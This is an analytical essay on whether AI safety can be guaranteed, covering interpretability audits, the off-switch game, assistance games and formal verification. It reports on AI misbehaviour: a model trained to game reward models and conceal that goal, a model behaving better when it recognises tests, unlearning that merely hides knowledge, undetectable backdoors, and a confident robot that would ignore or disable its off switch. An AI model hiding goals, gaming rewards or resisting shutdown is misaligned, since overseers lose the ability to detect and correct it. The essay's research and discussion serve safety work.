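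Readable neurons don't make a whole model readable, though. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, tested how many neurons one model needs for each token (a word or piece of a word). A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), extended the test to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons, so an explanation of its output would be much longer even if every neuron were labelled perfectly.

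Other researchers are also sceptical. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks Cammarata's essay is little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to explain neural networks, estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Neither his figure nor Cammarata's 90% is based on an agreed measure of understanding, and the two conflict less than they appear to, because a person can know what activates most neurons without knowing how millions of them together produce a decision.

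### Finding a hidden goal

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic tested something close to Russell's claim about unknowable objectives. It gave a model a secret goal and asked other researchers to find it.

The goal concerned reward models, the programs that score answers during reinforcement learning from human feedback. The researchers invented 52 flaws in these programs, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained the LLM on made-up documents describing the flaws, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had acquired the general goal of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly. The researchers then trained it not to reveal this goal when questioned.

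Four teams then had three days to investigate the model for worrying behaviour, without knowing the goal. Three teams had the model's parameters and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and did not find it. The successful teams searched the training data, tried to trick the model into revealing the goal, and used sparse autoencoders, which led some of them to features related to flaws in reward models.

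The experiment counts against Russell's claim that there is "no way to find out". It supports interpretability less strongly, because the fourth team lacked the training data as well as the parameters. That data contained documents that explicitly described the flaws, and there would be no such documents for a goal that an LLM picked up by imitating millions of writers. In a follow-up study, Anthropic's researchers also found a method that did not require examining the LLM's internals. LLMs can write the user's side of a conversation as well as their own, and when this one did so, it revealed information that it otherwise concealed.

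Bricken and colleagues later gave the same task to AI agents in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025). A single agent found the goal in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Because auditors can miss a goal even when they know there is one to find, an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model is clean.

Neurons can help with such searches. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) took models that had been trained to have planted behaviours and compared each neuron with the same neuron before that training, which helped an auditor find the behaviours. They also used this method to test techniques for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, and most of the techniques seemed only to hide it. A regulator who relied on the model's answers might have accepted that the knowledge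 was gone. But the comparison requires an earlier version of the model without the behaviour. Russell worries about goals that a model acquires while it first learns to imitate people, and no earlier working version of that model exists.

Researchers have also studied the internals of commercial models. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Researchers suppressed its internal representations of being tested, and it misbehaved somewhat more often. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda named this as one of the cases that influenced his approach. Suppressing these representations partly addresses the problem that a model's good behaviour in tests may depend on recognizing them, but only to the extent that the researchers found the right representations.

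By late 2026 researchers had real incidents to investigate in this way. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists reports on cybersecurity incidents and on unintended actions by Claude. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Investigators start from a known act and look for its cause, which is easier than searching for a goal that has not yet had any visible effect.

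Lindsey also reports that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. It now favours work that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring a model's activations for bad intentions it doesn't put into words. One reason is that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Nanda, Engels, Smith and colleagues (2025) had announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. These two leading teams changed their aims partly because they need useful tools sooner. Their decisions make Russell's scepticism about relying on complete understanding look more reasonable than it did when Amodei wrote his essay, though such understanding may still be possible.

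Nanda had already argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that interpretability tools would probably never be reliable enough to settle whether a very capable model was deceiving people. The tools miss some concepts and misdescribe others, and researchers have no known correct answers to check against, so they can't tell how much they have missed. If a search finds no sign of deception, the model may be honest, or it may represent deception in a way the tools can't detect. Nanda also considers tests of behaviour unreliable against a capable deceiver, but he still wants companies to use interpretability as one imperfect safeguard among several.

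### Ruling out every bad goal

To rule out every bad goal, researchers would have to account for every input a model might receive. If the network is small enough, they can test each one. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal, Kwa and colleagues studied tiny transformers, the type of network used in LLMs, trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers and 64 possible values for each, there are 64⁴ inputs, or about 17 million, and a computer can check them all. An LLM that takes 3,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has more than 10^14,000 possible inputs, which is too many to check.

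Understanding how a network works can shorten proofs about its behavior. If researchers can prove that a network always pays most attention to the largest number, by a known margin, they can handle huge groups of inputs at once. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies and checked that their approach carried over to 151 separately trained networks. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the mechanism, and more accurate understanding gave better guarantees. This is good evidence for Russell's view that guarantees and understanding go together. But the networks contained small irregularities that fitted no explanation. The proofs had to allow for the worst case for each one, and together these allowances weakened the guarantees considerably.

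Wilson Wu, Jaburi, Drori and Gross applied the method to a harder task in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024). Their networks had a single hidden layer and had learned the multiplication table of a mathematical group. The proofs took about 30% as long as checking every input, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. That 70% reduction is progress on networks small enough to check exhaustively, but it makes almost no difference to a number like 10^14,000. No comparable proof is known for a full-sized LLM.

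A less ambitious approach is to estimate how often a model does something very rare. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Hilton compared methods for estimating the chance of an output too rare to turn up in ordinary random testing, using language models with up to four layers. The best method searched for inputs likely to produce the output and then corrected for how unusual those inputs were. It beat a method that extrapolated from the model's internal activations, and both beat random testing. Such estimates could reduce the enormous number of trials that testing alone requires, but they still need an exact description of the inputs the model will face, which nobody can give for a chatbot open to the public.

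Russell's testimony also cited a theoretical limit on ruling out every bad goal. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains certain simple networks can hide a backdoor that no efficient method can detect, even with full access to the parameters and training data. The result concerns deliberate sabotage and is not evidence that ordinary training hides an LLM's goals so well. But it means that practical inspection cannot always rule out a backdoor in a network from a stranger, so a buyer would also need evidence about who trained the network and how.

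## What is a provably safe design, and could it work?

If nobody can prove a full-sized LLM safe, developers could build something else. Russell listed four lines of research into AI that is safe by design:

- Some systems learn what people want from their feedback or behaviour. Examples are RLHF, constitutional AI and assistance games.
- "Formal oracles" may only reason in ways that are provably sound, so they can't deceive people or give incorrect answers.
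- "Well-founded" AI consists of parts with precise meanings, from which engineers can work out how the whole will behave.
- Formal methods are techniques for proving that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what it must or must not do. The field is well established but overlaps little with AI research.

The promise about oracles needs qualifying, because sound reasoning from a false premise can still reach a false conclusion. The list also includes RLHF and constitutional AI, which Russell called porous in the same document. He regards RLHF as a special case of the assistance game, the approach he has done most to develop. But he concedes in a footnote that assistance games are "far from sufficiently well developed" for a regulator to require them, and he thought the other safe designs were no closer. He saw provably safe AI as something governments could mandate eventually.

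### Why a machine might leave its off switch alone

In an assistance game, a person and a machine both try to satisfy the person's preferences, but only the person knows what these are. The machine has to learn them from what the person does. Russell contrasts this with the "standard model" of AI, in which engineers give a machine a fixed objective. Such a machine has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve its objective once it is off.

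Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, which Russell co-wrote, asked when a robot would do better to leave the switch alone. The robot has a plan and three options. It can act at once, switch itself off, or describe the plan and wait while a person decides whether to allow it. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that the plan is worth +10 to the person and a 30% chance that it is worth −10:

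- Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, if the person always decides correctly.

Waiting is better by 3 because the person blocks the plan when it is bad. More generally, the paper proves that if the person decides rationally, waiting is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be good or bad. The robot must treat the person's decision as evidence about the plan, though, because it would gain nothing by waiting if it regarded a shutdown as a random event, like a lightning strike.

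People make mistakes, however. If the person decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 0.7(1 − e) × 10 − 0.3e × 10, or 7 − 10e. This beats acting at once only if e is below 0.3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where the toddler should not have an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human error.

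A well-known objection is that the robot's reason to wait disappears as it learns. Let p be the probability it gives to the plan being good, and e the person's error rate. Acting is then worth 20p − 10 and waiting 10p − 10e, so waiting is better only when e is less than 1 − p, the probability the robot gives to the plan being bad. Once the robot is 99% sure the plan is good, it does better to ignore a person who errs 2% of the time. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) cites this objection as the "problem of fully updated deference".

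Russell and his co-authors agree that a robot that knew exactly what to do should prevent a person from making a mistake. But they point out that even a robot with perfect knowledge of someone's preferences might lack a fact that the person has, and so choose something the person knows to be disastrous. They also warn designers that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

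This is a good reply when the person knows something relevant that the machine doesn't. It is less reassuring when the machine knows far more than its users, which is the case Russell worries about most. It also doesn't help if the machine is confident and wrong, because the calculation uses the machine's own estimate of p, however bad. In the game, the robot can learn about the person's wishes only by waiting for the person's decision. The paper acknowledges that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it could elsewhere, and then decide for itself.

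### An assistance game built from neural networks

The off-switch game is simple enough to solve on paper. Russell also co-wrote *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which tackles a much larger game. In a world based on the video game Minecraft, an assistant helps someone build a house without seeing the blueprint. There are more than 10^400 possible blueprints, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

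The assistant uses a neural network to predict which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. It then simulates many sequences of moves and picks a promising one. To train it, the researchers built a simulated builder meant to behave like a person, combining a planning program with a network trained on 18 recorded sessions of five people building houses.

With this simulated builder, the assistant completed about 26% of the house, and the number of actions the builder took fell from 245 to 179. Real people rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human assistant and 1.7 for an AI assistant trained by imitation. Training by imitation is roughly how companies begin to turn a language model into a chatbot. Participants were impressed that the assistant learned from corrections. After someone broke one or two misplaced blocks,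 it would break others like them.

These results show that assistance games can work beyond toy problems. But a trained network produces the assistant's beliefs about what the person wants, which play the role of p in the off-switch calculation. Laidlaw and colleagues found that this part of the network tended to fit the most recent houses too closely, and they had to add a term to the training to limit this. A similar fault in a more powerful assistant could make it too certain of a person's wishes and so give it too little reason to defer. The off-switch theorem applies to a robot that calculates correctly from its beliefs. It doesn't show that a particular network does so, or that its beliefs are reasonable.

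The researchers also sketch a version for LLMs, in which one LLM would play the user and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the user's task. They expect the assistant to ask more clarifying questions, and to have less reason to deceive the user because the judge would be given the real task. That seems plausible, but the judge would be another black box, which the assistant might learn to fool. In Minecraft, the training program could score every block against the true blueprint, but nobody has such a blueprint for human preferences in general. So Russell's complaint about LLMs also applies to an assistance game built this way. The training might give the assistant better incentives, but people would still need a way to check what it had learned.

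### Programs that come with proofs

Formal methods offer a way to check a program without trusting whoever wrote it. The computer scientist George Necula described one technique, proof-carrying code, in 1997. It works like this:

1. The owner of a computer publishes a safety policy, such as "no program may read memory outside its own area".
2. A developer writes a program, together with a proof that it obeys the policy.
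3. The owner's computer examines the program and works out exactly which mathematical statement would have to be true for the program to obey the policy.
4. A small checking program confirms that the developer's proof establishes this statement.
5. If it does, the computer runs the program. If not, the computer rejects it.

The computer derives the statement from the program it has received, so a developer can't attach a valid proof to a different, dangerous program. The developer also does most of the work, since finding a proof can be very hard but checking one is mechanical. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a checker needs only a few hundred lines of code, so people can trust the result without understanding the program or the proof.

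In his testimony, Russell proposed building this check into computer hardware to stop people from deliberately running unsafe AI. Policing the spread of software seems essentially impossible, he said, but only a few companies can make advanced chips. At first, the chips might require a digital signature from an authorized software producer. Later they would require a proof. Today's machines run anything not known to be malicious, whereas Russell's would "run nothing unless it's known to be safe". He admitted that the switch would be a huge undertaking. It would also do nothing about the chips people already own, and somebody would still have to write the safety policy.

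### The guaranteed safe AI framework

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* has 17 authors, including Russell and Bengio, and extends the idea from computer programs to their effects on the world. It calls for three components:

- A world model predicts what would happen if the AI produced a given output. It must be detailed enough to show whether the output would cause the harms in question, and it must represent its own uncertainty.
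- A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. Ideally, society decides this collectively.
- A verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or at least a reliable upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. Others must be able to check the result.

For a driverless car, the specification might be a ranked set of traffic and safety rules. The world model would cover the car's equipment, other road users and the weather. While the car drives, a monitor checks that conditions still match the model's assumptions. If they don't, a backup system takes over and enforces a smaller set of core rules.

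The paper ranks ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide. Ordinary testing ranks near the bottom of the scale for verifiers. Strong guarantees begin where the tester can calculate how much of the range of possible situations remains unexamined. The top-ranked specification encodes everything people might want in every context.

The guarantee can hold "even if the AI system remains uninterpretable", because the verifier can check a proposed output before anyone acts on it. People need to understand the world model and trust the verifier, but the AI itself can remain a black box. The framework therefore allows an exception to Russell's claim in Paris that guarantees require understanding. This is a promising way around step 1 of his argument, at least for outputs that a verifier can examine in advance, such as a computer program or a chip design. A conversation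 is much harder to check, because its effects depend on what the listener does next.

Tegmark and Omohundro, who also co-wrote the framework paper, take a stronger position in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They call mathematical proof the only path to guaranteed control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. They want chips, drones and DNA synthesizers that won't operate without proofs of safety. They also expect that the most powerful programs in use will generally not be neural networks, whose workings seem too messy to verify. Networks would discover useful algorithms, and other tools would turn these into ordinary code that a computer could prove correct. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes doing this with a small network that had learned to add. An automated tool extracted the network's algorithm as Python code, and his team proved that the code adds any numbers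 correctly. He called this a toy example, and it is a long way from extracting everything an LLM can do.

### What a proof leaves out

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This showed that the software was free of certain internal errors, but not that the landing would succeed or even that the computer wouldn't short-circuit. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk.

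Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can allow for its own errors. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A plan that is safe according to the model will stay safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Over a thousand steps, this bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand. The formula is useful because it shows how much depends on ε, but estimating ε requires evidence about the world, so the statistical problems of testing also apply to the world model.

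Such modelling can be very hard in biology. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence will not harm people would require simulating the human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds compares the task to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

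A commenter objected that Dickson had attacked a more ambitious proposal than the one in the framework paper, which suggests DNA synthesizers that provably can't make certain known pathogens. A synthesizer could check an order for those pathogens' sequences without simulating anybody. The objection is fair, and such a machine would be valuable, but it would not stop someone from ordering a dangerous sequence that nobody had thought to list.

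"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" also argues that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow. An arsonist needs to know much less about a building than an engineer who has to guarantee that it won't burn down. And even if the AI system did contain an accurate model of the world, people might be unable to read it.

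Specifying harm is difficult even where everything is digital. Russell wants proof that an AI system will not break into other computers, and a comment on Dickson's essay explains why this is so hard to provide. A developer might prove that a program never reads the wrong part of its own memory, or even that it resists a wide range of attacks. But to prove that the program will never trigger an unknown flaw in someone else's server, the developer would need to describe every such flaw in advance, because an attack might consist of requests that each look innocent. The developer could instead guarantee that the program contacts only approved machines, but this restriction would make it much less useful.

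Omohundro replied to Dickson in the same discussion that engineers don't have to verify every possible system, because they can design new ones to be easy to verify. This worked for seL4, the core of an operating system, built together with formal proofs of its properties. The reply is persuasive for locks, servers and other infrastructure, but it offers less for LLMs, which companies choose for their broad abilities and not because anyone can verify them. Hatfield-Dodds supports building verified tools but doubts that they could compete with generally capable AI or replace work on making it safe.

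### What AI-written proofs change

Tegmark and Omohundro divide producing proof-carrying code into four tasks: discovering an algorithm, specifying what the program must do, writing the program, and proving that it meets the specification. In 2023 they considered the last two the hard ones and wrote that seL4 had taken "gargantuan effort". Replying to Dickson the following year, Omohundro cited experts who expected that by 2026 AI would prove theorems as well as a human with a PhD.

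AI has since gone well beyond that and now produces long, computer-checked proofs, including solutions to famous open problems. This greatly weakens the objection that verification takes too much expert labour. It also makes Russell's hardware proposal more practical, because developers could use AI to write the proofs their programs would need. The AI that writes a proof can be a black box, or even hostile, as long as the checker and the safety policy are sound.

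Specification remains hard because nobody has stated what it means for an AI agent to do no serious harm as precisely as mathematicians can usually state a famous conjecture before anyone proves it. A checker can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement captures what people meant. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to draft specifications and to find cases where two drafts disagree. That should help, though people would still have to decide which draft was right.

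The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is putting some of these ideas into practice through Safeguarded AI, a programme launched under Dalrymple. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes a plan to give £18 million to a non-profit organization for machine learning research, and to test a "gatekeeper AI" in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA has since moved away from the machine learning plan and expanded its work on mathematical tools. Nora Ammann, another author of the framework paper, now directs the programme and has written a second version of its thesis. The core mission is still to build a mathematical toolkit for assurance, but ARIA expects the first applications to be in cybersecurity and microelectronics, where engineers can describe much more of the relevant world exactly than they can in a clinical trial.

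### Russell's doubts about perfect alignment

Russell thinks a complete specification is out of reach. In an October 2026 interview, he called perfect alignment unattainable and, according to InternetUA, said he regretted using the term "alignment" for AI's goals, which he had started doing in 2014. He also rejects the idea that developers can align a system once and then leave it to run. His example is King Midas, who stated his wish clearly and then watched his food and family turn to gold.

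This fits the assistance game well. If a machine can never be sure what people want, p should stay below 1, and the machine still has some reason to consult them. A design that assumes imperfect alignment is more cautious, because perfect alignment would remove much of the need for the off switch.

If nobody can write down everything people want, developers can prove only narrower claims about safety. They could prove that a system will not do certain forbidden things or, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, that a machine playing an assistance game will benefit the person it serves. But the second proof would need an accurate account of how people's behaviour reflects their preferences, and the paper concedes that even unlimited amounts of most kinds of data can't determine what those preferences are.

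In the same interview, Russell called on governments to take a more familiar step for now and require state certification of AI models before release. He compared the models to airliners, which can't carry passengers without lengthy trials and a safety certificate.
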